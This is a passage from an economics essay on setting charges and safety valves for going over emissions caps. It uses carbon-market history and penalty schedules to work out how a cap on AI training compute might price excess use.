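The best combination of permits and a ceiling price gained only about $2 billion more than the best tax. The ceiling was much more useful when the cap was badly chosen. Pizer tested a then-popular target, holding emissions at their 1990 level, and let firms buy extra permits at various prices.

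| Price of extra permits, per ton of carbon | Expected gain, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| $5 | 181 |
| $20 | 272 |
| $50 | 146 |
| $100 | −287 |
| No extra permits | −3,359 |

There was only about a 25% chance that firms would buy extra permits at $100 in 2010, but offering them at that price removed more than 90% of the loss.

These figures depend on harm that hardly varies with one year's emissions, because a year's emissions add only a little to the carbon already in the air. They don't measure the gains from regulating compute. But they show how useful a price ceiling can be as insurance against a cap that is far too tight, even if the government sets the ceiling well above the price it expects.

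### Thresholds

Critics objected that Pizer had left out catastrophes. If the climate has a threshold beyond which damage rises steeply, h is large and a firm limit should work better than a charge. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer 2003) tested this by making damage climb sharply beyond three degrees of warming. In the most extreme versions, six degrees destroyed more than 99 percent of the world's output. The best caps then beat the best taxes, but never by more than 10 percent, which could still amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. Either policy was far better than doing nothing.

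The advantage was small because a cap on emissions does not cap the temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of carbon causes. To be fairly sure of staying below three degrees, a government has to cut emissions by more than usually turns out to be necessary, whether it uses a cap or a tax. Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger, so limiting it gives less protection than in the example, where harm jumped after exactly two units.

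Pizer also found that a threshold strengthens the case for limits much less if nobody knows where it is. Suppose that crossing the threshold would cause a single loss of $800 billion, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere within the first 100 excess units. Each unit then has a 1 percent chance of crossing it, so the expected harm is $8 billion per unit. A charge of $8 billion per unit is therefore ideal again, despite the threshold.

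This weakens MIRI's argument that compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff. The comparison is a good reason to go slowly, but not to choose a limit over a charge. If the possible loss were $80 trillion, the expected harm per unit would be $800 billion, and a charge of that size would stop all excess compute in the example as surely as a ban. Whether irreversible harm deserves more caution than its expected size would justify is a separate question.

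### Does a safety valve abandon the cap?

Environmental groups have often opposed safety valves. In *What is the "safety valve"?*, a post for the American group Environmental Defense, Mark MacLeod objects that a safety valve "destroys the cap", because if firms can always buy more permits, nobody can be sure that emissions will fall far enough to avoid the worst of global warming. He adds that a ceiling on permit prices reduces the reward for inventing cleaner technology.

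Jacoby and Ellerman had some sympathy for this worry. They calculated that a safety valve of $25 per ton of carbon, rising by 7 percent a year, would have left the United States short of its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for many decades and perhaps forever. They expected constant argument over the unmet target, and thought politicians would give up the price rather than the target. They also said that businesses that thought the target too strict feared the government would win them over with a low price and then raise it rapidly.

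Pizer replies that governments would probably relax a very expensive cap anyway. Firms that expected this would have a reason to make their costs look high, for example by delaying research or keeping old plants open. If the price of extra permits is fixed in advance, firms gain nothing by doing this. On innovation, Murray and colleagues answer that a policy should encourage new technology only when it is worth its cost. The innovation objection is also weaker for compute than for carbon, because a high permit price would reward more efficient training methods, which could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer permits.

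MacLeod is right that a cap with an unlimited safety valve no longer fixes the total. That is a small problem when a little more of the activity does only a little more harm, as with one year's carbon emissions. If harm jumps just above the cap, the possibility of a government giving in to pressure for exceptions is a poor reason to sell them from the start. Still, a developer halfway through a promising training run could press for an exception by arguing that stopping would waste billions of dollars, and a very high charge fixed in advance might be better than a concession that officials negotiate in a hurry.

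Another difficulty arises if several countries have safety valves and let firms trade permits across borders. Jacoby and Ellerman warn that the lowest price ceiling would then apply in all of them. Firms would buy extra permits from the government with the lowest charge and use or resell them elsewhere. If the United States and China allowed trade in compute permits, they would therefore have to agree on the charge as well as the cap.

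### A limited reserve

Murray and colleagues suggest keeping the ceiling price but limiting the number of extra permits. The regulator would hold a reserve of perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the annual cap. Shortly before firms had to surrender their permits, it would auction the reserve with a minimum bid equal to the ceiling price. If permits were cheaper on the open market, nobody would bid.

In the example with Alder, Birch and Cedar, the regulator might hold a reserve of ten permits and set the minimum bid at $3 million. If Cedar alone needed ten more, it would get them at that price and total use would be 110 units. If another developer also wanted ten, the two would bid against each other and the price would rise above $3 million, but total use would still be 110. The reserve would guarantee the public a maximum, but developers would no longer know in advance what extra permits would cost.

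The restriction also prevents a rush to buy permits through the safety valve. Most permit systems let firms bank unused permits, or save them for later years. If firms expect a tighter cap, they will want to buy as many permits as possible at today's ceiling price. They can react years in advance. Prices of American sulfur dioxide permits climbed steeply in 2004, when the government was debating a tighter cap that would start in 2010. Forbidding firms to bank the permits they buy at the ceiling price would not solve the problem, because they could use those first and save their ordinary ones. Murray and colleagues estimate that a stockpile worth one year's emissions could delay cuts in carbon dioxide by five to ten years.

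Compute developers might do the same. If new evidence of danger led them to expect a lower cap, an unlimited safety valve would let them stock up at the old price just when there was more reason for restraint.

However, Murray and colleagues argue that banking can make a cap better than a tax even for greenhouse gases, reversing the usual conclusion from Weitzman's formula. When firms learn something that makes a tighter cap likely, permits become more valuable at once, so firms start to use fewer, whereas a tax stays the same until the government changes it. The argument holds only if firms can predict future policy well and can borrow permits from later years as well as save them. Murray and colleagues doubt that real markets would fully meet those conditions, which is partly why they recommend the reserve.

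The reserve also seems to answer some of the objections from environmental groups. Seventeen of them wrote to President Clinton in 1997 to oppose a safety valve, but in 2008 leading groups, including some that had signed that letter, supported a Senate climate bill with a reserve.

### When people disagree about the harm

Economists disagree about whether a unit of compute does any harm at all. Few of them doubt that a ton of carbon does some harm, though they disagree about how much.

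In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list many harms that AI developers impose on other people, from lost jobs and higher electricity bills to the risk of catastrophe. They see three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to pay for oversight. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority when other laws would need more votes. But Faivre and Cen want taxes to supplement other rules, not replace them, and they consider privacy loss and discrimination poor candidates for taxation.

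A charge suits some of these harms well. In a part of Ohio with many data centers, for instance, an electricity company told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from those centers. Such harm probably grows fairly steadily with electricity use, so h is small. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, apparently the first such tax in the United States. A buy-out charge on training compute would be a clumsy substitute for such a tax, because data centers also use electricity to run finished models and to do work unrelated to AI.

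The economist Brian Albrecht opposes compute taxes in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He notes that businesses use compute to make other things, such as new drugs and weather forecasts, and that taxing it makes them all more expensive. Economists generally advise against taxing such inputs to raise revenue. That advice still allows a charge that corrects a harm, but Albrecht doubts that compute does any net harm to others. The whole industry may learn to make chips more cheaply as more are made, and AI may lead to inventions whose benefits its developers never capture. If these benefits to others outweigh the harms, the government should subsidize compute instead of charging for it.

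Albrecht argues that nobody has shown that a tax would be right. He does not recommend a subsidy either. He is wary of arguments from side effects in general, and admits that Nvidia may already capture most of the benefit of learning to make better chips. He also expects trouble in defining taxable compute and in stopping developers from moving abroad, but a permit system would face both problems with or without a buy-out charge.

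Neither Albrecht nor Faivre and Cen put a figure on the net harm of another unit of compute. Some invented figures, again in billions of dollars, can show how a legislature might act on such a disagreement. Suppose it considers three views:

- Each excess unit brings other people a net benefit of 2.
- Each excess unit does harm of 8.
- Two excess units are harmless, and each further unit does harm of 100.

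If the legislature gives these views weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the expected harm is 2.7 for each of the first two units and 12.7 for each unit after that. Whether a is 6 or 14, units beyond the second are worth at most 12 to developers, which is less than the expected harm. A limit of two units is therefore ideal, even though the legislature is 90 percent sure that harm does not jump.

If the legislature instead gives the third view a weight of 5 percent and splits the rest equally, the expected harm beyond the second unit falls to 7.85. When a is 14, developers should then be able to buy about four more units. Two extra permits combined with a charge would suit the legislature in either case, and it would only have to change the charge from 12.7 to 7.85.

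The legislature would also have to consider whether its weights depend on a. If a turned out to be 14 because models had become much more capable, a jump in harm might also be more likely. A charge of 7.85, based on the average risk, would then be too low just when developers wanted to buy.

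## How have carbon and pollution markets set the charge?

Most governments have set these payments by adding a wide margin to the permit price they expected, or by settling on a figure that industry and consumers would tolerate. Governments have rarely compared value and harm as Weitzman did, and estimates of the harm from an extra ton have played a small part.

Laws set the amount of the charge in different ways. Some specify a sum of money and raise it with inflation. China and South Korea charge a multiple of the market price, while several American carbon markets require firms to hand over extra permits instead of money. When a government lawfully allows firms to exceed the limit, it normally publishes the price of doing so in advance.

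| Scheme | Rule | Amount for each missing permit | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market | Fixed penalty | €100 plus inflation, and the missing permit | Emissions Trading Directive, Article 16 |
| UK carbon market | Fixed penalty | £100 plus inflation, and the missing permit | Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020 |
| US Acid Rain Program | Fixed penalty | $5,200 for 2026, and the missing permit | Clean Air Act, section 411 |
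| China | Multiple of market price | 5 to 10 times the price | Interim regulations of 2024 |
| South Korea | Multiple of market price | Up to 3 times the price, at most 100,000 won | Emissions trading act of 2012 |
| RGGI (US Northeast) | Payment in permits | 3 permits | Each state's own regulations |
| California | Payment in permits | 4 permits | State cap-and-trade regulation |
| Washington State | Payment in permits | 4 permits | Climate Commitment Act |
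| California | Price ceiling | $102.52 in 2026 | State cap-and-trade regulation |
| Washington State | Price ceiling | $80 in 2026 and 2027 | House Bill 1975 |
| Australia | Price ceiling | A$82.68 in 2025–26 | Safeguard Mechanism rules |
| UK Renewables Obligation | Buy-out charge | £67.06 in 2025–26 | Renewables Obligation Order 2015 |
| Massachusetts renewable standard | Buy-out charge | $40 since 2023 | State energy regulations |

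The last two schemes promote renewable electricity. Suppliers have to hand in certificates for renewable power and pay for each certificate they lack.

### Fixed sums

The European penalty began at €40 per metric ton in 2005 and rose to €100 in 2008, when most analysts expected permits to cost far less. It now rises each year with EU inflation, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, and by a rough calculation has reached about €135. S&P Global's *Energy Transition Highlights* (2026) put the price of a permit at €70.23 on February 26, 2026. An operator one permit short would therefore pay about €135, plus about €70 for the permit it still owed, nearly three times the cost of complying on time.

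The make-good obligation matters most when permits are expensive. In February 2023 the European price briefly passed €100, which was close to the penalty. If operators had owed only the penalty, a further rise would have made paying it cheaper than buying permits. Because they also owed the missing permits, defaulting made sense only for an operator that expected the price to fall by more than the penalty within a year.

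The US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from power stations, has a much larger penalty relative to the permit price. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per ton in 1990, and each year the Environmental Protection Agency multiplies that figure by the rise in consumer prices since 1989. EPA (2025) gives a factor of 2.6001 for 2026, which makes the penalty $5,200. A power station that emits more than its permits cover must pay without waiting for a demand, and must also give up permits to offset the excess.

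Congress set the penalty above the permit prices forecast in 1990, which went up to about $1,500. The same law offered a small number of permits for direct sale at $1,500, but EPA later dropped the sale because the market price stayed so far below that. When permits peaked at around $1,600 at the end of 2005, the penalty had risen with inflation to about $3,000. Power stations have since cut their emissions so much that permits sell for less than a dollar at EPA's auctions, and the penalty is more than 5,000 times that price.

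That gap has done little damage because permits are easy to find, and a power station can buy one for very little instead of paying the penalty. A penalty that is far too high would be much harsher on a developer like Cedar, whose rivals may have no permits to sell.

Britain left the European market after Brexit and kept a similar penalty, £100 plus inflation. The National Audit Office's *UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025) gives an average permit price of £37 for 2024, so the gap between the penalty and the price was wider than in the EU. The two markets are about to link, and firms should be able to use either side's permits in both from January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems* (2026). If one market had a lower price ceiling, linking would extend it to both. The lower penalty should not spread in this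 way, because a firm that defaults where the penalty is lower still owes the permit.

### Multiples of the market price

Until 2024, a Chinese company that surrendered too few permits risked a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, however many it was short. Following the rules cost companies more than breaking them, as Dialogue Earth's *First carbon trading regulations released* points out, and many falsified their data. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued tougher regulations in January 2024. Latham & Watkins' *China Releases Carbon Allowance Trading Regulations* (2024) describes a fine of five to ten times the average market price in the month before the deadline, along with a cut in the company's free permits.

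Suppose a company is short by 100,000 permits when they cost 100 yuan each. It saves 10 million yuan by not buying them. The old fine would have been at most 0.3 percent of that saving, while the new one is five to ten times the saving, or 50 to 100 million yuan.

Chinese permits cost around 100 yuan in late 2024 and about half that in autumn 2025. The fine per missing permit therefore also fell by half, without any change in the law. So did the saving from not buying a permit, so breaking the rules became no more attractive. A fixed penalty behaves differently, as a comparison at three permit prices shows. In this comparison, the penalty is €135 and the permit price stays the same the following year.

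| Permit price | Fixed penalty alone | Fixed penalty plus the missing permit | Fine of five times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €135 (13.5 times the price) | €145 (14.5 times) | €50 (5 times) |
| €70 | €135 (1.9 times) | €205 (2.9 times) | €350 (5 times) |
| €300 | €135 (0.45 times) | €435 (1.45 times) | €1,500 (5 times) |

When the permit price spikes, a fixed penalty alone becomes a cheap way to avoid complying with the cap. Requiring firms to make good the missing permits as well keeps default more expensive than buying permits, but only somewhat. A penalty set as a multiple of the price remains just as strong a deterrent. When the price collapses, a fixed penalty becomes very large relative to the price, whereas a multiple may be too small to be worth collecting. A weak penalty does less harm then, because a low price usually means that permits are plentiful.

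A charge set as a multiple of the permit price also gives firms no relief from a shortage. A fixed charge limits the permit price, but if doing without a permit always costs five times the permit price, firms will keep bidding however high that price goes. A legislature that also wants a safety valve would have to add one separately.

South Korea's law partly ties the fine to the market price of permits. The fine can be up to three times the average market price but never more than 100,000 won per ton, so the limit takes effect once permits cost more than 33,333 won. In early 2020, when permits cost around 40,000 won, the fine could be at most 2.5 times the price. By 2023 the price had fallen below 10,000 won, and the largest possible fine was under 30,000 won. If permits ever cost more than 100,000 won, a firm that cared only about money and owed nothing beyond the fine would pay it rather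 than buy permits, and the fine would work as a price ceiling.

The European Commission's first draft of the carbon market law, in 2001, would have set the penalty at a fixed sum or twice the market price, whichever was higher. That would have protected the cap if permit prices spiked and kept the penalty substantial if they collapsed. The final law kept only the fixed sum.

A penalty linked to the market price needs an official measure of that price. China uses a one-month average, which stays close to what a firm would save by defaulting but can be distorted by a few unusual trades. Britain uses an official price for some civil penalties, and the UK ETS Authority's *UK ETS carbon price for use in civil penalties 2026* (2025) bases it on twelve months of futures prices ending in November 2025. That average is hard to distort but slow to reflect changes in the market price.

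Price distortion would be a serious risk in a compute market with only a few developers. Suppose the only trade in the month before the deadline is a single permit that Alder sells to Birch for $500,000, as part of a larger deal between them. A fine of five times the market price would then be $2.5 million for each missing permit. If another unit of compute is worth $5 million to Cedar, it would gain by defaulting. The regulator could avoid this by basing the fine on the price from its own auctions, or by setting a minimum fine.

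British officials have also found that linking penalties to the carbon price is too harsh in some cases. Hospitals and small emitters have simpler obligations than other operators, but their penalty for under-reporting emissions rose with the carbon price. The UK ETS Authority (2024) judged this disproportionate to what larger operators faced for a similar breach, even though a larger operator's breach did more damage to the market. It proposed a flat £10 per metric ton, adjusted for inflation.

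### Paying in permits

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power stations in the northeastern United States. A power station that ends a three-year compliance period without enough permits must hand over each missing permit plus two more. RGGI (2013) calls this rule "treble damages" and does not apply it to shortfalls at the yearly checks within the period. States can also impose fines. California and Washington require four permits for each missing one.

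The amount follows the market, so no one has to calculate an official price. RGGI permits sold for $22.25 in September 2025 (RGGI, 2025), which put the cost of each missing permit at about $67. A year later the auction price was $37.65 (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion for investments*, 2026), and the cost of a missing permit had risen to about $113. Washington's price fell from $64.56 in June 2026 to $39.50 in September (Jones, *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement with California*, 2026), which reduced the cost of four permits by about $100.

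| Scheme | Recent permit price | Cost of being one permit short | Multiple of the permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €70.23 (February 2026) | About €205 | 2.9 |
| RGGI | $37.65 (September 2026) | $113 | 3 |
| California | $32.48 (August 2026) | $130 | 4 |
| Washington | $39.50 (September 2026) | $158 | 4 |
| Acid Rain Program | Less than $1 | About $5,200 | More than 5,000 |

Penalties in the European and American carbon markets are similar multiples of the permit price, although the markets use different rules. The similarity is partly luck, because if permit prices doubled, the European multiple would fall to about 2 while the American ones would not change.

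Payment in permits can also reduce total training below what the government intended. Suppose Cedar again uses ten units more than its permits cover, and the regulator applies RGGI's rule. Cedar then owes 30 of next year's hundred permits. If the regulator cancels all 30, only 70 units remain for new training, and the total over two years is 180 instead of 200. The regulator could restore the total to 200 by cancelling only ten and auctioning the other 20 again.

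Finding the permits may be the harder part for Cedar. It receives 30 a year, so surrendering the permits it owes would leave none for training. Buying them from Alder and Birch, who value a unit at $8 million, would cost at least $240 million, for an excess that was worth $50 million. RGGI's power stations don't face this difficulty, because they can buy from dozens of other companies and from financial investors. In a market with three developers, a threefold penalty could in effect ban Cedar from training for a year, or let its rivals dictate the permit price.

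### Prices for lawful excess

A buy-out charge has to satisfy both people who want the limit to hold and people who fear its cost. When California's legislature ordered a price ceiling for the state's carbon market in 2017, it told the regulator to consider the effect on households and businesses, existing prices in the scheme, the full social cost of a ton of emissions, the risk of companies moving elsewhere, and the cost of meeting the state's climate targets. It gave no formula for weighing the social cost, which is an estimate of the harm from emissions, against the other factors.

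The California Air Resources Board set the price ceiling at $65 for 2021 and has raised it by 5 percent a year plus inflation. Firms can buy at that price only after two reserves of ordinary permits run out. The board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists about 67 million permits at $65.31 and 90 million at $83.92. Market prices have stayed far below both levels. Permits sold at the auction's minimum price of $27.94 in February 2026 and reached $32.48 in August, according to the board's *California and Quebec release summary results from 48th joint cap-and-trade allowance auction* (2026).

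California also keeps its penalty above its price ceiling, so a firm always does better to buy lawfully at the ceiling than to break the rules. The penalty is four permits, which cost at least $112 even at the auction minimum, while the ceiling is $102.52. If a compute regulator charged $3 million for lawful excess but fined unlawful excess only $2 million, developers interested only in money would ignore the lawful option.

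Washington's ceiling is more plainly a political decision. House Bill 1975, passed in 2025, fixed it at $80 for 2026 and 2027. The Environmental Defense Fund noted that the second step of the state's reserve would otherwise have cost more than $80 in 2026, so the new ceiling was below a price that was meant to apply first. The regulator had to lower the second step, and it chose the midpoint between the first step and the ceiling largely for simplicity, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Details related to planned implementation of House Bill 1975 (2025)* (2026).

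The law also slowed the decline of the cap and added about 14 million permits to the reserve, nearly 13 million of them from the budgets for 2031 to 2040. In the month before the compliance deadline of November 1, 2027, firms can buy permits at the ceiling price, but only if the reserve is empty and they still need more. The reserve mostly moves emissions from later years to earlier ones, but sales at the ceiling would add permits beyond the cap.

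Washington plans to join California's market by the same month. If one state then sold permits at $80 and the other at about $100, firms in both would want the cheaper ones, as Jacoby and Ellerman predicted. Jones attributes the fall in prices in September partly to growing confidence that firms in Washington will soon be able to buy California's cheaper permits.

Australia's Safeguard Mechanism gives each large industrial site an emissions limit and lets it cover any excess with carbon credits. In 2023 the government promised to sell credits to these sites at A$75, rising each year by inflation plus 2 percentage points. At the time, credits traded at about half that price. The government wanted heavy industry to know the most it would have to pay for a credit, while leaving enough room below that price for an ordinary market.

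The British government set the buy-out price for its Renewables Obligation to limit how much suppliers could add to customers' electricity bills. The price began at £30 per certificate in 2002 and rose with retail prices. The regulator returns the buy-out payments to suppliers in proportion to the certificates they have handed in. Handing in a certificate saves a supplier the buy-out price and earns it a share of what other suppliers have paid, so a certificate can be worth more than the buy-out price.

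Refunds like these would weaken a charge on a large AI developer. Suppose the regulator shared out Cedar's $30 million in this way. The three developers surrender 100 permits between them, so each permit earns a refund of $300,000. Cedar surrenders 40 permits and gets back $12 million, which cuts the cost of its excess from $3 million a unit to $1.8 million. Alder and Birch receive $9 million each, so they may start to favor a scheme in which somebody always exceeds the limit. To keep the full charge, the regulator would have to exclude the payer from the refund or spend the money on something else.

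US states with renewable electricity standards call their charge an "alternative compliance payment", and each state sets its own. Massachusetts began with $50 per megawatt-hour in 2003 and raised it with inflation to more than $70 by 2020, while renewable power became much cheaper to build. It then cut the charge to $40 in three yearly steps to limit the cost to electricity customers. A charge on compute could go out of date in the same way, and faster, if better algorithms changed the value of a FLOP every few months.

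### What happened when a reserve ran out

RGGI uses a limited reserve of allowances, like the one Murray and colleagues proposed, instead of a price ceiling. It releases allowances from the reserve when an auction would otherwise clear above a trigger price. The trigger price started at $13 in 2021 and rises by a fixed 7 percent a year.

In 2025, firms bought all the permits in RGGI's reserve for the year, which had a trigger price of $17.03, and the price kept rising. At the first auction of 2026, in March, bidders asked for 3.3 times as many permits as were on offer. RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) records that the auction released the entire reserve for the year, more than 7.8 million permits, at a trigger price of $18.22. Permits still sold for $24.99. The June auction had no reserve left to release, and permits sold for $35.

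Between the two auctions, the futures price rose above $55. The states announced on May 8 that they were watching the market and might consider changes if auction prices stayed high. According to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026), the price fell to $37 because traders feared that the states would intervene. It soon recovered to about $45 when traders decided that the states could do little to lower prices in 2026.

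Power stations were not short of permits. In its May statement, RGGI (2026) estimated that about 60 million surplus permits were in circulation. But the cap was due to tighten sharply in 2027, which gave firms and investors good reason to buy early. Companies with no emissions to cover bought 42 percent of the permits in the June auction. The limit on RGGI's reserve meant that only 7.8 million permits were lost to the kind of rush that Murray and colleagues feared, but also that none were left when prices climbed further.

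Caiazza (2026), in *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas*, a critical commentary on the scheme, reports that the states then added about 3.5 million permits from their own set-aside accounts to the September auction and 2.2 million to the next one. Even so, futures were above $47 in November. A preset rule is supposed to make hurried concessions like these unnecessary.

In their latest program review, finished in July 2025, the states enlarged RGGI's reserve from 2027. There will then be two reserves a year of about 11.75 million permits each, the first with a trigger price of $19.50 and the second $29.25. Both triggers will again rise by 7 percent a year. If permits still cost more than $37 by then, the auctions will release both reserves quickly, and no rule will stop the price from going higher.

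The EU ties its emergency release to recent prices instead. If the average permit price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average of the previous two years, the EU releases 75 million permits. This trigger cannot go out of date, but it responds only to sudden jumps. RGGI's price in September 2026 was 1.7 times its price a year earlier, and a steady rise at that rate could continue for a long time without triggering a release under the EU's rule.

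The new RGGI reserves are also large relative to the cap. In 2027 they total 23.5 million permits, about a third of the 69.8 million ton cap, whereas Murray and colleagues had suggested 10 to 20 percent. The cap falls to about 9 million tons by 2037, but the reserves stay the same size. If firms bought everything in both reserves, permits for 2037 would cover about 32.5 million tons, more than three and a half times the cap. The states count this as a 60 percent cut from the 2025 level. Without the reserves, the cut would be nearly 90 percent.

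## What happened where paying was cheaper than complying?

When RGGI's reserve ran out in 2026, permit prices roughly doubled. In southern California in 2000, permit prices rose more than tenfold within a year, and some power companies paid the regulator instead of buying permits.

### Southern California's smog market

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, began in 1994. It gave almost 400 factories, refineries and power stations permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and cut the number of permits each year until 2003. At first there were far more permits than the firms needed. Permits sold for $1,500 to $3,000 per ton until 1999, so many firms put off installing cleaner equipment. EPA later evaluated the program and found that such equipment typically takes 18 to 36 months to install.

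In the summer of 2000, California ran short of electricity and power companies started up old boilers that had no pollution controls. South Coast AQMD, the region's air-quality regulator, reports in *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) that permits for 2000 rose from an average of $4,284 per ton in 1999 to over $45,000. It also reports that power companies made 67 percent of the purchases of permits expiring in December, though they had received about 14 percent of that year's permits. The price peaked in February 2001 at $62 a pound, or $124,000 per ton, according to South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003).

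Two power companies settled with the regulator for exceeding their limits. The city's utility, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, warned officials that it would run out of permits. It expected to exceed its limit by up to 100 tons and agreed to pay $14 million (Los Angeles Times, *DWP to Pay Pollution Penalty of $14 Million*, 2000). AES, a private company, exceeded its limit by roughly 590 tons without buying any permits, and the regulator fined it $17 million (Los Angeles Times, *Air Panel Fines Power Plant $17 Million Over Pollution*, 2000).

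AES therefore paid about $14 for each excess pound. At the year's average price of about $22.50 a pound, permits would have cost it almost $27 million, if it could have found them. The utility paid at least $70 a pound, which was more than the peak permit price, but it had earned an extra $45 million by selling spare electricity. Under a preset charge, both companies would have paid the same rate. Instead, the utility, which had warned the regulator, paid about five times as much per pound as AES, which had not.

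On top of the fine, the regulator had kept AES's three plants at half capacity since November, when electricity was extremely valuable, and it required AES to install $37 million of pollution controls. The regulator kept some of the fine. South Coast AQMD's *Approve Expenditure Plan for One-Time Revenue* (2001) proposed spending $2.5 million of it on clearing a backlog of permit applications and $2 million on legal costs. A compute regulator that kept the fines it collected would similarly gain when developers broke the rules.

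In May 2001 the regulator barred power stations from buying permits and ordered them to install the best available controls, in most cases by the end of 2003. In the meantime, they could lawfully exceed their permits by paying a mitigation fee. The fees paid for emission cuts elsewhere, and stations also had to make good the excess through an equal deduction from their permit allocations over the next two years. Only four power stations applied, all in 2001. Small firms could buy extra permits from a separate fund for $7.50 a pound, but none did, because the market price soon fell far below that.

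Luong, Chau and colleagues (2005), in the regulator's yearly audit, give the totals.

| Year | Permits (tons) | Emissions (tons) | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 21,013 | 20,775 | 1% under |
| 2000 | 17,197 | 20,491 | 19% over |
| 2001 | 15,693 | 15,721 | 0.2% over |
| 2002 | 14,044 | 10,943 | 22% under |
| 2003 | 12,484 | 9,942 | 20% under |

Power station emissions fell by 90 percent between 2000 and 2003, which Luong and colleagues attribute to the new controls and lower electricity production. The fee can't have contributed much, since so few power stations used it. Total emissions over those four years were slightly less than the total number of permits, so the later cuts made up for the overshoot.

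The episode damaged confidence in the market. In 2025 the regulator was still working to move RECLAIM's firms back to conventional rules (South Coast AQMD, 2025).

### Fuel economy fines in the United States

Since the 1970s, the United States has set Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards for the average miles per gallon of each carmaker's fleet. A carmaker that falls short can use credits it earned by beating the standard in other years, buy credits from a competitor, or pay a fine. For a long time, the fine was $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon. In an example from NHTSA (2016), the federal agency that enforces the standards, a company that makes a million light trucks averaging 19.7 miles per gallon against a standard of 20 would owe $16.5 million, or $16.50 per truck.

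This payment is legally a civil penalty, but the industry treats it as a charge. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), the carmakers' trade association, described it as "a legitimate compliance option". General Motors also includes it among its ways to comply, in a statement quoted in Motor1's *GM, Stellantis Fined $363M For Failing To Meet US Fuel Economy Standards*.

Few carmakers had paid by 2016. The amounts grew as the standards became stricter. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $156.6 million for its 2016 and 2017 models and $235.5 million for 2018 and 2019, and that General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. This was General Motors' first fine under the program, according to F&I and Showroom's *GM, Stellantis Pay Record Fines* (2023). Just Auto reports a further $190.7 million from Stellantis for 2019 and 2020.

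The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) explains that less efficient vehicles were profitable enough to cover the fines. It also describes a long fight over the size of the fines, which began when a new law required agencies to adjust old penalties for inflation.

| Date | Decision | Fine per tenth of a mile per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | NHTSA raises the fine | $14 |
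| December 2016 | After carmakers object, NHTSA delays the increase | $14 from model year 2019 |
| July 2017 | NHTSA suspends the increase; a court overrules it in 2018 | Uncertain |
| July 2019 | NHTSA cancels the increase; a court overrules it in 2020 | $5.50 |
| January 2021 | NHTSA delays the increase again | $14 from model year 2022 |
| April 2022 | NHTSA restores the increase | $14 from model year 2019, then rising with inflation |
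| July 2025 | Congress abolishes the fine | $0 |

For most of that time, a carmaker could not know whether missing the 2019 standard by one mile per gallon would cost it $55 or $140 per vehicle. It had to design the vehicles years before finding out.

Congress kept the fuel economy standards but cut the maximum fine for missing them to $0.00, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains. By Stranlund's rule, the price of a permit can't exceed the charge, so credits for beating the standard should have lost their value. A company that had built efficient cars partly to sell its credits would have lost that income.

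The change was also retroactive. *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that NHTSA told carmakers they would owe no fines for any model year since 2022. Companies that had spent money to meet those standards were therefore worse off than competitors that had waited. In December 2025 the government then announced a reset of the standards themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) presents the zero fine as protection for the American car industry.

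### New Zealand's fixed-price option

Firms in New Zealand's carbon market could once pay the government NZ$25 instead of surrendering a permit. This was a buy-out charge in the strict sense, and firms could pay it as often as they liked.

The option set no limit on total emissions, which became a problem as the government tried to match the number of permits to its climate targets. In 2017, the government decided in principle to auction permits and develop a different price ceiling, according to *NZ ETS improvements*, a presentation on the reforms. Evans reported in *Auctions, permanent forests, added to ETS* in December 2018 that the new ceiling would be a limited reserve. The government kept the old option at NZ$25 for another year so that firms would know what to expect.

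The reserve's trigger price soon rose far above the price of the old option. After a successful legal challenge to the reserve's first settings, the government doubled the trigger price for 2024 to at least NZ$184, ICAP reports. Demand then proved weak. In 2025 the market price stayed below the auctions' minimum of NZ$68, and all four auctions failed. The government permanently withdrew the 6 million unsold permits, along with 7.1 million in the reserve, according to ICAP's *New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme*.

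New Zealand's old price ceiling could have let emissions grow without limit, and the one that replaced it was so high that it had no effect in 2025. The permits in the withdrawn reserve would also be unavailable in a later shortage.

### Alberta's fund

The Canadian province of Alberta sets emissions limits for large industrial sites. A site that exceeds its limit can either pay into a government fund at a fixed price or hand in credits. It can buy credits from cleaner sites or from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. The limits generally depend on how much a site produces, so there is no fixed cap on total emissions. The current version of the scheme, TIER, began in 2020.

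The Government of Alberta's *TIER compliance workshop 2025* (2025) shows how many metric tons firms covered by each method. Dividing the payments by the tons gives the average price.

| Year | Fund price per metric ton | Obligations covered by paying the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | C$21 on average | 56% |
| 2020 | C$30 | 89% |
| 2021 | C$40 | 64% |
| 2022 | C$50 | 86% |
| 2023 | C$65 | 43% |
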